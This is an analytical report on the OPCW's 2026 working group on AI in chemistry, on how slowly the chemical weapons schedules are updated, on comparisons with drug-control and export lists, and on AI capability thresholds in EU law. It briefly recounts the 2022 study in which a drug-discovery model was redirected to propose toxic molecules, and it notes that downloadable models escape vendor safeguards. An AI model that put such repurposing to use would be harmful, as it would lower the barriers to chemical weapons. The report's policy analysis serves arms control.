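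### From databases to a working group

The OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the group's final report, traces the Board's interest to 2012. In its survey for the Third Review Conference, the Board noted that scientists were sharing more data worldwide and that databases of chemicals were growing, particularly for biologically active compounds. Machine-learning systems learn from databases like these, though the Board was describing data rather than AI.

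Five years later, participants at the Board's workshop in Brazil on emerging technologies discussed uses of AI. The Board's 2018 report had a section on big data, informatics and AI, and recommended that the Board and the Secretariat keep assessing these fields. The Board followed up with a two-day workshop in June 2022, where members learned about the use of AI in discovering drugs, automating laboratories and planning chemical syntheses. Its 2023 report advised the OPCW to monitor AI-assisted chemistry closely and to consider the opportunities as well as the risks.

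For eleven years, the Board mostly advised the OPCW to keep watching. In April 2024, Director-General Fernando Arias brought ten outside experts to the OPCW for two days. AiXist (2025), a civil-society consortium concerned with AI risks, names IBM, Google DeepMind and Accenture among the organisations that took part. The Board recommended a working group at its session of 27 to 31 May, and Arias announced it to the Executive Council in July.

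In October 2024 Morocco and the OPCW held a conference in Rabat on AI and the Convention. The 190 participants came from 46 member states, fewer than a quarter of the membership, but all five regional groups were represented. An OPCW Secretariat note (2025) describes the working group as building on the momentum of Rabat and earlier events, although Arias had announced the group three months before the conference. Rabat seems to have mattered more for setting out what governments wanted from AI. The conference highlighted the need to make AI's benefits available in every region and to help developing countries carry out the treaty, and the group later made two recommendations on this.

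### The group's procedure

Arias asked the group to use its one-year mandate to summarise current and near-term progress in six areas:

- predicting how to make a chemical;
- automated and remote production;
- the quality and protection of data;
- predicting the properties of chemicals and their spectra, the measurements that laboratories use to identify them;
- combining data from several sensors;
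- simulation and training.

He also wanted to know what red flags might reveal misuse of AI, which tools the OPCW could already use, how AI might affect verification and which existing safeguards could help.

Catharina Müller-Buschbaum of the consulting company Accenture, a Board member, chaired the group, and Hajar Mousannif of Cadi Ayyad University in Morocco was her deputy. The 15 members represented 14 member states. Only three members served on the Board during the group's year, a much smaller share than in the group on convergence. The smaller share makes sense because the OPCW's expertise is in chemistry, and many important advances in AI begin outside that field.

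Some members worked for companies with a stake in the subject, including one from Google DeepMind and one from Chemical.AI, a synthesis-planning company that also supplied an invited speaker. The group would have struggled to judge such tools without people who build them, but it also had to advise the OPCW on how to deal with the companies that make them. The measures it proposed for vendors are all voluntary, but this need not reflect the companies' influence, because the OPCW has no power to impose stricter ones.

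After an informal online meeting in January, the full group met in the Netherlands in April and September and in Shanghai in June. Members also met online every two weeks from March to November, and some gathered in December to draft the report. Governments could follow the work, with a delay of two to three months, through summaries of the full meetings. The Secretariat distributed the OPCW's *Summary of the First Meeting* (2025) in June, *Summary of the Second Meeting* (2025) in September and *Summary of the Third Meeting* (2025) in December.

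The group heard 26 presentations: 10 from its own members, 13 from invited experts and three from Secretariat staff. The invited experts came from companies such as IBM and NVIDIA, from universities in several regions, and from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors verify nuclear declarations. Four subgroups divided up the six areas. The whole group then discussed their findings and agreed on every recommendation by consensus.

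Members wrote the report with help from Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, which turned their contributions into draft text and kept track of successive versions over several months. According to an annex, experts reviewed the work at every stage, but they missed an error in the glossary, which the group also wrote with AI assistance. It defines a large language model as a program that mimics human experts by using knowledge bases and inference rules. That describes an expert system, a much older technology, whereas large language models learn from large amounts of text. The mistake does not affect the findings, but it shows that human review, which the report recommends, can miss a fluent error.

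### Planning how to make a molecule

Chemists often plan how to make a molecule by working backwards from it to simpler starting materials. Software trained on large databases of reactions can now propose such plans. Researchers and companies use it to develop medicines and materials, and the group found that it saves time.

The security concern is about expertise. According to the group, highly toxic chemicals have been difficult to produce illegally because producers need hands-on experience in correcting failed reactions and scaling up production, as well as access to starting materials, special equipment and supply chains. Planning software can replace some of the expertise, and the group concluded that it lowers the technical barriers to planning a synthesis. But it does not provide the materials or equipment, so its overall effect on a would-be producer is smaller than its effect on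 planning.

How much smaller is unclear. The group drew on presentations and published research, much of it reviews of the field. The report cites no trial that compares what people achieve in a laboratory with and without AI. Its conclusion about lower barriers is plausible but based on expert judgement.

Companies sell planning tools as online services and as software for their customers' own computers, and some tools are free to download. The group found that some providers check their users very little or not at all. It recommended that the Secretariat keep an up-to-date list of vendors, pay special attention to tools that anyone can use without verification, and tell the companies about the risks. The report also describes three safeguards that vendors could adopt:

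- checking who users are and, where appropriate, why they want advanced functions;
- blocking attempts to design prohibited or especially dangerous chemicals;
- testing a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it.

The group took the idea of testing from proposals for AI models in biology. Testing before release could work for any tool. The other two safeguards work only if the provider keeps control of the tool, as an online service does. Once someone has downloaded a free model, its developer can no longer check users or reliably block requests. Talking to vendors would still help the OPCW learn which tools exist and how their makers control them.

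### Laboratories at a distance

The group examined two kinds of automated laboratory. Customers of a cloud laboratory send instructions for experiments over the internet, and the provider's robots and staff handle the chemicals. The report cites an April 2025 publication in which the research organisation RAND counted 15 organisations offering such services. A self-driving laboratory goes further, using software to choose the next experiment based on the last results. Most automated laboratories are still in advanced research settings, but commercial equipment is making them easier to set up and use.

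Cloud laboratories could weaken some of the usual signs of a weapons programme. Authorities often look for suspicious purchases of chemicals and equipment, but the customer may buy neither. The Convention's duties fall mainly on the country where the laboratory is, and the customer may live in another. Evidence of misuse would be in the provider's records, such as who logged in and what they ordered.

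The group therefore proposed that the OPCW draw up a list of indicators of AI misuse to help national authorities, possibly through workshops with experts from member states. Two examples are an unusual pattern of questions on a planning platform and work on toxic chemicals "without legitimate context". The second is difficult to judge because a team developing an antidote might make the same requests as a team developing a weapon. Someone would still have to find out the purpose of the work, as they do under the general purpose criterion.

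Some of the evidence is reassuring. Automated laboratories can keep detailed digital records of every step, which could make their work easier to audit than work at an ordinary bench. According to one review that the group cites, the safety and security concerns are manageable if people remain accountable and operators protect their systems against intruders. The group recommended that the OPCW monitor the field formally, work with leading developers and run practical exercises, but it did not call for restrictions. The exercises might supply some of the direct evidence that the report lacks.

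### Estimating toxicity without an experiment

AI models can estimate how toxic a molecule is or how easily it evaporates without anyone making it. The strongest figures in the report come from a 2018 paper by Thomas Luechtefeld and colleagues, whose model predicted the results of nine kinds of toxicity test with an average balanced accuracy of 87 percent. When the animal tests were repeated, they gave the same result only 81 percent of the time.

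This result is impressive for ordinary chemical safety, but it does not show that a model can assess a new nerve agent equally well. Models are most reliable for molecules similar to those in their training data, and there is very little public data on the chemicals that governments added to Schedule 1 in 2020. The group suggested using AI to estimate these chemicals' properties, to give the OPCW an initial idea of whether its protective measures were adequate. In 2022 Keunhong Jeong and colleagues similarly used machine learning to estimate the vapour pressure and toxicity of possible Novichok agents. Such estimates need laboratory confirmation, but they can help inspectors decide what to investigate first.

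Jeong was a Board member and led one of the working group's subgroups. The report cites four papers with him as first author. Some overlap is natural because few scientists publish on this subject, but it gives the OPCW another reason to have outside laboratories check the methods. The group recommended workshops with the OPCW's designated laboratories and said that any AI-assisted method would have to meet the strict standards for verification.

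Prediction may be more immediately useful in detection. Instruments can fail to recognise a chemical that is missing from their reference libraries. AI can predict spectra for molecules that no laboratory has measured, which gives analysts something to compare with an unknown sample. It can also suggest a structure from an unknown spectrum. The group saw this as a way to prepare for a new agent before anyone uses it. After the Salisbury attack, the Board had to ask governments for reference data.

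The OPCW is testing such ideas through its AI Research Challenge, which supports research into ways AI could strengthen its work. Britain has supported the project. The working group expected it to provide useful information on predicting compounds, spectra and properties, and on chemical forensics. The group called this a first step towards learning how far the OPCW can trust computer-generated data.

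Weapons developers can use the same predictions. In 2022 Fabio Urbina and three colleagues reported that they had redirected a commercial drug-discovery model and that it then generated tens of thousands of molecules it predicted to be very toxic. Some were related to known chemical weapons. The study became the standard example of how AI for medicine could be misused, and the working group took it as evidence that such models can reduce the expertise needed to find dangerous molecules.

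The result concerns the earliest stage of developing a weapon. A prediction does not show that a molecule is as toxic as the model estimates, that anyone can make it, or that it would work as a weapon. The study therefore fits the Board's 2002 view that new methods shorten only the early stages. The automated laboratories described in the group's report are a better reason to revisit that view, because they can do some of the practical work.

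### Thousands of unlisted relatives

Paragraph 93 of the OPCW report, one of the two that deal most directly with the schedules, states that the known chemical weapons have thousands of possible analogues, or close chemical relatives, that "may possess similar lethality but fall outside current control parameters". The group proposed using AI to identify such chemicals, because the tools a weapons developer could use to search for them would also let the OPCW find them first.

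According to paragraph 94, the Secretariat could use AI to look for ways to make known or possible agents using unscheduled ingredients. The results could reveal "blind spots" in verification, where someone might get around the schedules. Recommendation 14 combines both ideas in cautious terms, advising the Secretariat to "explore the utility" of AI tools for mapping the chemicals around known agents. It also extends the work to how toxic and stable the chemicals are and how easily instruments could detect them.

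The report does not advise governments to add, remove or move a chemical. It comes closest in paragraph 200, where the group suggests that predictions could help identify chemicals that might deserve consideration in future amendments. The report names no candidates, so it gives a government little to put in a proposal.

This silence does not mean that the group found the lists adequate, because Arias had not asked it to assess them. Hotchkiss, who was the Board's secretary, and Mousannif also described the analysis as "policy-neutral" in their presentation of the findings, *Temporary Working Group on Artificial Intelligence*, and left political considerations to the Director-General and member states. This neutrality was a choice, however, since the Board itself had recommended in 2018 that changes to the schedules be considered.

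The report does not prove that AI has made the lists obsolete. The group gave no source for the figure of thousands of analogues and said only that they may be as lethal as the known agents. The general purpose criterion already prohibits all of them as weapons, and listing them would achieve little if nobody produces or sells them. Unscheduled ingredients are a more practical concern, because companies may already be trading them.

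If the Secretariat does this mapping, it will have to decide how much to publish, as governments did with the Novichok agents. Recommendation 14 does not address this, or how a finding would reach a member state willing to propose a change to the lists.

The report does not set an AI capability threshold either, meaning a level of chemical ability at which a model would require new safeguards. The group noted that the OPCW has no mandate to govern the misuse of AI, although it thought the organisation could contribute to certification standards. Testing models before release comes closest to a threshold, but the group left this to vendors and did not say what result should stop a release. Some AI developers have set their own thresholds for chemical risk, which the report does not assess. The group would have had difficulty proposing a threshold because it had no measurement of how much any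 particular tool helps its users.

### Work for the Secretariat

The report groups its recommendations under five headings.

| Area | Recommendations | What the group asked for |
|---|---|---|
| Continued monitoring | 1–2 | Regular attention to AI and automated laboratories |
| Outreach and engagement | 3–6 | Links with AI bodies, journals and vendors; a list of signs of misuse |
| Verification | 7–9 | AI to process declarations, find anomalies and identify chemicals |
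| Organisational readiness and training | 10–14 | AI staff, virtual training, a secure chatbot, mapping of possible agents |
| Capacity building | 15–16 | Training for member states; partnerships between countries |

Only the last of the 16 recommendations asks member states to act themselves. States with advanced AI would form partnerships with states that have less, on the model of an OPCW programme that has paired laboratories since 2002. The other 15 are addressed to the Secretariat or the OPCW as a whole, so action is possible without a vote on each item, as with the Board's 2023 report. Governments would still have to pay for new staff and computer systems.

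The most concrete proposal concerns declarations. About 90 states submit them, in any of six languages. Nearly a third use non-standard formats, including handwriting, and declarations range from half a page to more than 2,000 pages. Staff type the data from the non-standard ones into the OPCW's system. The Secretariat therefore lacks the structured data it needs to notice trends, or to see quickly when one country's declared exports of a scheduled chemical do not match another's declared imports.

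The group recommended an AI system that would read, translate and organise old and new declarations. It based the idea on the IAEA's experience with nuclear reports. The IAEA keeps its system off the internet, preserves each document exactly as the government submitted it and leaves decisions to people. The group wanted the OPCW to adopt the same principles and begin with a small trial. The group's example of mismatched trade records is a good reason to run the trial, because the OPCW already has the information in its files.

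These improvements in processing declarations would make better use of the existing schedules, but they cannot reveal a chemical that nobody has to declare. Mapping possible agents addresses what the schedules leave out, so the two proposals complement each other. Processing declarations is much easier to start, since the IAEA has already tried it.

### What has changed since 2025

The group's mandate ended in December 2025, although some footnotes date from as late as February 2026. Much of the evidence is older, including the comparison with animal tests from 2018 and the study of toxic molecules from 2022. The report's paragraph on AI agents, systems that can pursue a goal through many steps with little supervision, cites no source. Developers have since released newer models, including successors to the one used to help write the report.

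As of October 2026, the passage on agents is probably the most outdated part of the report. Planning and prediction are done on computers, so better software improves them directly. Physical laboratory work also depends on robots, materials and people, so it is likely to change more slowly. The report's account of what software can do is therefore best read as a minimum, but its concern about combining software with automated laboratories still holds.

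The group expected its report to become outdated and concluded that no single time-limited assessment could be enough. It asked the OPCW to continue monitoring through staff assessments, expert meetings or smaller groups of Board members, but did not specify how often these should happen or what development should prompt a new review. The convergence group left the same gap in 2014. The proposed indicators are signs that someone is misusing a tool, not that the tools have become much more capable, so they do not fill this gap.

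### How the OPCW and governments responded

The report is dated 3 March 2026, and the OPCW announced it on 11 March in a press release, calling it a landmark, according to the catalogue of the Sussex Harvard Information Bank. The Executive Council was meeting that week. Korczynski (2026) welcomed the recommendations on Germany's behalf in *Statement of Dr. Nikolaus J. Korczynski*, along with two new OPCW posts, an AI Advisor and a Biochemistry Science Policy Advisor. The UK government also welcomed the Board's advice on emerging technologies in its *Statement to the 111th Session of the Executive Council of the OPCW*.

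The new posts are the clearest sign of how the OPCW responded. They match the group's request for staff with AI expertise, and the OPCW had created them by the time it announced the report. But one adviser cannot build the systems the group described, and the group had also asked for data scientists and software engineers.

Governments were commenting before the Board's next regular session, its fortieth, which the OPCW had scheduled for 5 to 8 May 2026. Under the terms of reference, the Board and the Director-General decide whether the group should continue. The Board also had a working group on chemical forensics, which was due to report in early 2026. Arias had told the Board in 2025 that AI remained a priority but that members should keep a broad perspective. The decision on how much of the report to carry out now rests mainly with his successor, Sabrina Dallafior.

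Some of the training the group wanted is already taking place. *我国将打造更多禁化武履约领域人工智能公共产品* (周, 2026), a report by the Chinese news agency Xinhua, describes a four-day course in Hangzhou, China, on AI for chemical safety and security. Experts from 15 organisations taught nearly 50 participants from 31 countries. The course, the second of its kind, included lectures, a tabletop exercise and site visits under the theme of trustworthy AI and responsible use. At the opening, Chinese vice-minister Xie Yuansheng offered more shared AI tools for carrying out the Convention and help for developing countries.

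## Judging whether expert review keeps the schedules current

The AI group proposed mapping the chemicals that the schedules leave out, but nobody had asked it whether the schedules are still good enough. Counting missing chemicals would not settle that, because the lists are only one part of how the treaty works. Four tests come closer:

- coverage: whether the chemicals that worry specialists are on the lists;
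- timeliness: how long it takes to get from the first warning to a rule;
- usability: whether laboratories have the data they need to find a listed chemical;
- uptake: how much of the Board's advice the OPCW and governments act on.

### Coverage

Governments appear to have changed the schedules only once. Kelle (2022), in *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals*, notes that the lists stayed the same from April 1997 until June 2020, when four new entries took effect. In April 2025 the Board referred to "ongoing discussions" about adapting the Annex, and a draft Thai regulation of May 2026, which updates national law to match the treaty, covers only the same four entries. The Sussex Harvard Information Bank lists 25 OPCW documents from mid-September to early November 2026, and none is a proposal to change the schedules. The catalogue is incomplete and the period is only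 seven weeks, but the Director-General has to send any proposal to every member state, so a new one would be hard to miss.

Specialists were considering a longer list more than 20 years ago. *Maximizing the Security Benefits from the First Review Conference* (Pearson, 2002) describes a NATO workshop that Pearson co-directed in Bratislava that September. Its 41 participants, from 16 countries, included the Board's chairman and three other members. One discussion of new toxic chemicals named five kinds. Governments have since added two of them to the schedules, the Novichok agents and certain carbamates, but not bioregulators, fentanyl-type drugs or most toxins.

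How serious the omissions seem depends on what the schedules are for. Chlorine and the common fentanyl medicines are left out for good reasons, but the omission of epibatidine, which has no established medical use, is harder to justify. The thousands of possible relatives of known agents that the AI group mentioned are weak evidence of a gap. No outside test can measure the gap left by agents that governments have kept secret.

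### Timeliness

The table gives the main dates for the four subjects on which the Board has advised most.

| Subject | First public evidence | First mention by the Board | Recommendation | Decision | Entry into force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novichok agents | Early 1990s: claims of a Soviet programme | 2011 | July 2018: consider changing the schedules | 27 November 2019 | 7 June 2020 |
| CNS-acting chemicals | October 2002: Moscow theatre siege | By November 2017, probably earlier | April 2018: prepare to identify them after an attack | 1 December 2021: an agreed interpretation | None, as no chemical was added |
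| Unlisted chemicals made biologically | Late 1980s: already normal in industry | November 1998: the Conference referred the question | September 2012: count them as "produced by synthesis" | None by October 2017 | None |
| AI-enabled chemistry | 2022: study of AI-generated toxic molecules | 2017: workshop in Brazil | May 2024: form a working group; March 2026: 16 recommendations | No change to the lists | None |

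The Novichok agents were added to the schedules about 28 years after the first public claims about them. The formal procedure, from the first proposal to entry into force, took less than 20 months of that. In Modern Diplomacy's *Rethinking Chemical Weapons Governance in the Age of AI*, Onzila Aziz writes that listing took almost 17 months after the Salisbury poisoning, but the Conference took nearly 21 months to decide and the change took effect after 27. Seventeen months is roughly the time between the Board's advice and the decision. On any of these figures, most of the delay came before a government had proposed anything.

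Some experts had wanted to act much earlier. At the Bratislava workshop, participants suggested that governments could already have used the amendment procedure for the Novichok agents, which the negotiators would probably have included had they known about them in 1992. One contribution proposed adding them to Schedule 1, though it conceded that governments might wait until their second Review Conference. About six weeks later, the Board reported "no compelling need" to amend the schedules. This caution was reasonable because the published evidence was poor. But the workshop had also recommended agreeing in advance on how to decide which chemicals to add or remove, which required no evidence about any particular agent.

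The Board was partly responsible for the delay over chemicals made biologically. It endorsed an answer nearly 14 years after the Conference asked the question. Pearson's account shows that participants in Bratislava had considered much the same answer in 2002, including an exemption for plants that make only food and drink. After the Board endorsed its answer, governments went at least five years without agreeing on it.

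The Board discussed AI early, at a workshop held five years before the best-known demonstration of its misuse. The working group then finished within about 14 months of starting, so a group with a fixed deadline can evidently work quickly. However, it had no rule to propose, so its speed is little evidence of how fast governments would adopt one.

After a schedule change enters into force, there is a further delay while each member state applies it at home. Guidance from the OPCW (2020) told governments that they would have to review their existing laws. According to ChemRadar (2026), a news service on chemical regulation, Thailand published its draft update on 15 May 2026, almost six years after the new entries took effect, and invited comments for a month. Thailand may have had other powers over these chemicals in the meantime, but a firm reading only the national list would not have found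 the chemicals on it. The date of entry into force therefore understates how long a rule takes to reach the companies and customs officers who have to apply it.

The next survey may at least reach governments sooner. In April 2025 the Board's secretary recommended finishing the report for the Sixth Review Conference by early autumn 2027, according to the OPCW. If the conference meets in the spring of 2028, delegations would have about half a year to read the report, compared with less than twelve weeks in 2023.

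### Usability

Listing a chemical does little for inspectors if no laboratory can identify it. Kelle cites two Executive Council decisions, from March 2021 and March 2022, that added data on the newly scheduled chemicals to the OPCW's analytical database. The first came nine months after the schedule entries took effect. Reference data let a chemist identify a substance, but an inspection team needs to know much more than that, and in 2023 the Board still found large gaps in what was known about the new chemicals.

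The position had improved by April 2025, when the Board noted that the published literature on these chemicals had grown and that someone should compile it to see which gaps remained. Scientists from the Dutch research organisation TNO reported that a commercial skin-decontamination kit had worked very well against three of the newly listed nerve agents. The OPCW Laboratory confirmed that the test samples it sends to designated laboratories could contain the new chemicals. Work on the carbamates seems to be further behind. Vinod Kumar, an Indian defence scientist who develops colour-changing detectors for nerve and blister agents, told the Board that he had not yet tried his method on them and that their lower reactivity might make them hard to detect.

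Ricin and saxitoxin are a more striking case. Both have been on Schedule 1 since 1997, but the OPCW did not run its first trial proficiency test for biotoxins until 2024. Proficiency tests check whether laboratories get the right answer on unknown samples, and the treaty required them for other scheduled agents. Before 2024, laboratories had practised on toxins only in less formal exercises.

Inspectors also need data on chemicals that are not on any schedule. In a May 2026 note, the OPCW explains which unlisted chemicals can go into the database inspectors take on site. Some are included because they could cause a false alarm when inspectors check for chemicals in two of the Schedule 2 entries. Others are breakdown products or known impurities of scheduled agents. A database restricted to scheduled chemicals would therefore make inspectors worse at finding them.

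The body that checks this data works much faster than the amendment procedure. The OPCW (2025) describes how its Validation Group evaluates measurements on both scheduled and unlisted chemicals and recommends them for the main database. The group planned to meet in April 2026 and met again in September. Governments can improve detection of an unlisted chemical within months if somebody supplies the data. Data does not solve every problem, though. In 2023 the Director-General was still encouraging work on how to confirm beyond doubt that an attacker had used chlorine, which laboratories have known for more than two centuries.

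### Uptake

*The Provision and Adoption of Scientific Advice* (2024), a blog post on the Board's role, points out that others have to carry out the Board's advice and that their decisions are never purely technical. A fair measure of uptake should therefore separate advice that the Director-General and Secretariat could carry out from advice that required governments to act.

The table covers 13 recommendations whose later history is fairly well documented.

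| Advice | Who had to act | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Develop analysis of biomedical samples (2002) | Secretariat | First laboratories designated in 2016 |
| Consider reviving the convergence group every five years (2014) | Director-General | No second group by 2023 |
| Consider a group on chemical profiling (2023) | Director-General | A group on chemical forensics first met in March 2024 |
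| Consider a group on CNS-acting chemicals (2023) | Director-General | No group by March 2026 |
| Introduce a proficiency test for biotoxins (2023) | Secretariat | First trial in 2024 |
| Set up a group on AI (2024) | Director-General | Began work in January 2025 |
| Recruit experts in emerging technologies (2025) | Secretariat | New posts, including an AI adviser, by March 2026 |
| Treat salts like the listed chemical (late 1990s) | Governments | Not adopted in practice |
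| Define ricin to include all its variants (1999) | Governments | Left out of the Conference's decision in 2000 |
| Count biological processes as synthesis (2012) | Governments | No common view by October 2017 |
| Consider reviewing all three schedules (April 2018) | Governments | No general review; discussions continuing in 2025 |
| Consider listing new nerve agents and their precursors (July 2018) | Governments | Agents listed, precursors not |
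| Share data on the newly scheduled chemicals (2023) | Governments | More published; gaps remain |

The Director-General and Secretariat acted on five of the seven recommendations that were within their power. Governments acted on two of the six within theirs, and only partly in both cases. The sample is small and over-represents advice with a visible result. Most of the Board's recommendations are to monitor a field or try out a method, and it is much harder to check whether those were followed. The difference between the two groups is still large enough to be informative, and it is consistent with the Board increasingly addressing its advice to the Secretariat.

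A Director-General's endorsement of the Board's advice is weak evidence that the advice produced results. In his 2023 response, published with the Board's report, Arias supported the recommendations as a whole, but only one of the two groups the Board had suggested was set up.

The OPCW has shown that it can keep such a record. In July 2013 the Executive Council asked for a list of everything the Third Review Conference had agreed to do, and the OPCW's *Updated Matrix of Actionable Items Identified at the Third Review Conference* (2019) shows that staff were still updating it six years later. The next two conferences produced no agreed list of tasks. CWC Review Conference Report's *The closing of the Fifth Review Conference and some reflections* (2023) found some positive aspects in that year's events, but such a general assessment cannot be checked item by item.

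### Do the lists need to be longer?

People who consider the schedules adequate base their case on the general purpose criterion. Pearson's report said it was wrong to see a gap over the Novichok agents, because the treaty's definitions already covered them and nobody had ever meant the lists to be comprehensive. Later events support this view as a matter of law. Governments have condemned the use of chlorine and imposed sanctions over epibatidine, although neither chemical was on a schedule.

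The general purpose criterion covers every chemical, but it needs national laws and officials to enforce it, and it is not much use in a country where no law applies it to companies. In 2002 only about 46 percent of member states had told the OPCW about criminal legislation to implement the treaty. In 2023 CBW Events reported that many still had incomplete national measures. Kelle recommended in a report that governments reaffirm and clarify the criterion at the 2023 Review Conference, which ended without an agreed text.

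Critics of the lists reply that officials and companies work from lists, whatever the treaty says. Kelle questions whether the 2019 amendment solved the underlying problems of compliance or only hid them for a while, and he sees built-in limits in using a list to carry out a general ban. Aziz adds that AI can propose toxic molecules and alternative ingredients faster than the treaty's procedures can respond. The Novichok dates show that the lists lag, but they are weaker evidence that earlier listing would have prevented the Salisbury attack. The clearest problem was that laboratories and hospitals were unprepared, and listing did not fix that quickly, so a shortage of data seems to have done more harm than the missing entries.

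The case against longer lists is about cost and disclosure. In 2008 the Board worried about extra reporting and inspections. Industry representatives in Bratislava did not think that new technology posed a major threat to the treaty, and wanted every country to apply the existing rules first. Under the Schedule 1 rules that the OPCW explained in 2020, operators of some facilities have to give 180 days' notice before starting work. But this burden falls only on people who handle the chemical, and the Secretariat knew of no industrial use for the agents added in 2020. The objection is therefore weak for poisons that nobody sells, although it is strong for medicines and common chemicals.

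A better argument against listing an obscure agent is that the entry could reveal useful information about it. Governments can limit what an entry reveals, and to some extent they did. Kelle notes that neither the Annex nor the OPCW's technical documents call the new entries "Novichok". Anyone can find the connection in the open literature, so leaving out the name probably helps diplomacy more than it preserves secrecy.

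The most ambitious alternative is for inspectors to rely less on lists and judge what a plant can do and whether its products make sense. Pearson's report favoured moving in this direction for plants making unlisted chemicals. Small, flexible factories were replacing large ones, and some could fall below the reporting thresholds and still pose a risk. Inspectors would concentrate on whether a plant's activities matched its stated purpose and spend less time confirming that it held no Schedule 1 chemicals.

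This approach suits AI-designed molecules and fermentation plants, where a list of names is least helpful. It also demands more of inspectors and the states that host them. Workshop participants heard that some governments had restricted inspectors' equipment, that inspectors had rarely taken samples in the first five years, and that 24 hours might be too short for a proper inspection. Judging a government's conduct is harder still. In October 2021, 45 member states used the treaty's clarification procedure to question Russia about the poisoning of Navalny. According to CBW Events, delegations complained in May 2023 that they had received no substantive answers. With a list, inspectors can at least check for named chemicals without first having to establish a government's intentions.

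The best-supported position combines these views. The ban itself does not need longer lists, but the lists should include a few more chemicals with little peaceful use. Better data and more flexible inspections would probably do more good than many new entries. Replacing the lists would be a mistake while inspectors still depend on governments' cooperation for everything else.

### Drug control and the Australia Group

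Two other bodies keep lists of hazardous chemicals and have changed them more often. The UN Commission on Narcotic Drugs, which has 53 member states, decides which drugs are controlled under the international drug treaties of 1961 and 1971. The World Health Organization's Expert Committee on Drug Dependence, a panel of independent specialists, first reviews the evidence, usually in October, and the Commission votes the following March. In March 2025 the Commission placed six substances under control, five months after the committee reviewed them. Four were nitazenes, a family of strong synthetic opioids.

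Carfentanil allows a direct comparison because it belongs to the fentanyl family, which the Board has warned about. The committee reviewed it in November 2017, and the Commission put it under the strictest controls in March 2018. These controls aim to stop abuse and trafficking, so they do not settle whether police may use such a drug against a crowd. But they give governments a reason to watch who makes and ships it, which the chemical schedules do not.

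The drug system's voting rules do not explain much of the difference. The Commission can list a substance under the 1961 treaty by a simple majority, but the 1971 treaty requires two thirds of its members. The OPCW's Conference can also decide by two thirds, and its procedure for changing the schedules has tight deadlines. In practice the OPCW tries much harder to reach consensus before voting, which could explain a delay of months but not of decades.

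The more important difference is that, before any vote, the World Health Organization can start the process itself under the drug treaties. The 1971 treaty makes its assessment "determinative as to medical and scientific matters". The Commission may still weigh economic, social and legal factors, so governments make the final decision, but they can't avoid making one. By contrast, the OPCW's Board can write a warning that no government ever turns into a proposal. Annual drug reviews also help, because nobody has to decide each time whether to hold one. Drug experts have an easier task in one respect, since police seizures and hospital cases bring them new evidence every year, while weapons programmes are secret.

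The drug lists can be updated quickly, but their coverage is still poor. Governments have reported more than 1,200 new psychoactive substances to the UN drugs office, and the Commission adds only a handful a year. Producers can change a molecule slightly and sell the result until the committee catches up. Even a quick procedure will always struggle to keep up if it lists substances one at a time, which is an argument for entries that cover whole families.

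The Australia Group is an informal arrangement through which 42 countries and the European Union coordinate controls on exports that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. In February 2020 it added two dozen precursors to its common list, including some for the Novichok agents. The Conference's decision three months earlier had added no precursors, and its new schedule entries had not yet taken effect.

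The group decides by consensus, a stricter formal rule than the OPCW's, and it has no independent scientific board. Its members are mostly allies with similar views of the threat. Their commitments are political, and each government makes its own licensing decisions, so agreeing to a new entry is easier than amending a treaty. The drawback is that Russia, China and most other countries are outside the arrangement. The group also asks its members to control unlisted items when they suspect a weapons purpose, an approach similar to the general purpose criterion.

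Neither comparison suggests that better scientific reports alone would make the schedules change faster. Under the drug treaties, governments must decide on expert findings, and the Australia Group has fewer disagreements to settle. The OPCW could adopt a rule similar to the drug treaties' without giving up its nearly universal membership, but governments would have to amend the treaty to give the Board a right to propose changes.

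### Signs that a review is failing

The most obvious warning sign is a list that changes only after an attack, when the review has already missed its main chance to help. The schedules have been amended once, and that was after an attack. One case cannot establish a pattern, but it would be a good sign if the next addition were an agent that a government proposed based on the Board's evidence before anyone had used it.

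Another sign that expert review is not keeping the schedules current is that the same question comes up at every review and gets the same answer, as with the Board's advice on salts. Either governments have good reasons to reject that advice and should say so, letting the Board move on, or nobody is responsible for deciding.

Advice to "continue monitoring" can also hide a failure if reviewers don't specify what should prompt a new assessment, as happened with the convergence and AI groups. Reviewers can then deliver reports on time for years and still miss when action is needed.

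When the Board has to keep asking for the same data, the governments it advises may not be responding. It has asked twice for information on the new nerve agents. The literature had grown by 2025, which suggests the problem is easing, but a third request in the report for 2028 would be a bad sign.

A review may also be failing if its lists only grow. Governments have added four entries since 1997 and removed none, although the Board raised the question of removals in 2018.

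## Who sets and updates AI thresholds now

The OPCW's working group on AI left capability thresholds to others. Since 2023 European and American lawmakers have set some in law, and the largest AI developers have written their own. Depending on the threshold, the European Commission, a state legislature or a company's directors can change it.

### Training compute and measured capability

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act sets a threshold of 10^25 operations, above which it presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities". A capability threshold describes what a model can do. For example, OpenAI has a "High" level for a model that could give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat.

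Compute is the easier of the two to apply. Developers plan how much they will use long before they finish a model, so they can tell in advance whether the extra duties will apply, a point the law firm Pinsent Masons takes from the AI Act's recitals. But the number of operations is a poor indicator of a model's chemistry knowledge. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, said in February 2026 that understanding what AI systems can do would let governments move from "rough measures" to risk-based guardrails, according to SpaceDaily.

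Capability is closer to the harm governments want to prevent, but it is harder to measure. Testers need a finished or nearly finished model, and they may miss an ability if they do not try hard enough to bring it out. Someone also has to decide how much help counts as "meaningful".

The laws discussed here apply only to general models. California's law covers "foundation models", which developers train on broad data and design for a wide range of tasks, and the EU's thresholds apply to "general-purpose" models. These laws cover the large chatbots, but many specialised chemistry tools probably fall outside both definitions, including the drug-discovery model that Fabio Urbina and his colleagues redirected towards toxic molecules in 2022 and much of the synthesis-planning software that the OPCW group examined.

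### The European Union's number

Under the AI Act text in the European Commission's *Article 51*, a general-purpose model can be classed as having "systemic risk" in two ways, and this classification brings duties such as assessing risks and reporting serious incidents. The model may have high-impact capabilities, which the Commission is to evaluate with suitable tools and benchmarks, or the Commission may decide that its capabilities or impact are equivalent, based on criteria such as the number of users. Compute is only a shortcut to the first route, since the law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training compute exceeds 10^25 operations.

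A company whose model passes the threshold must notify the Commission's AI Office within two weeks, but it can argue that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, that argument must rest on the model's capabilities, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). Passing the threshold therefore creates a presumption of systemic risk that the company can try to rebut.

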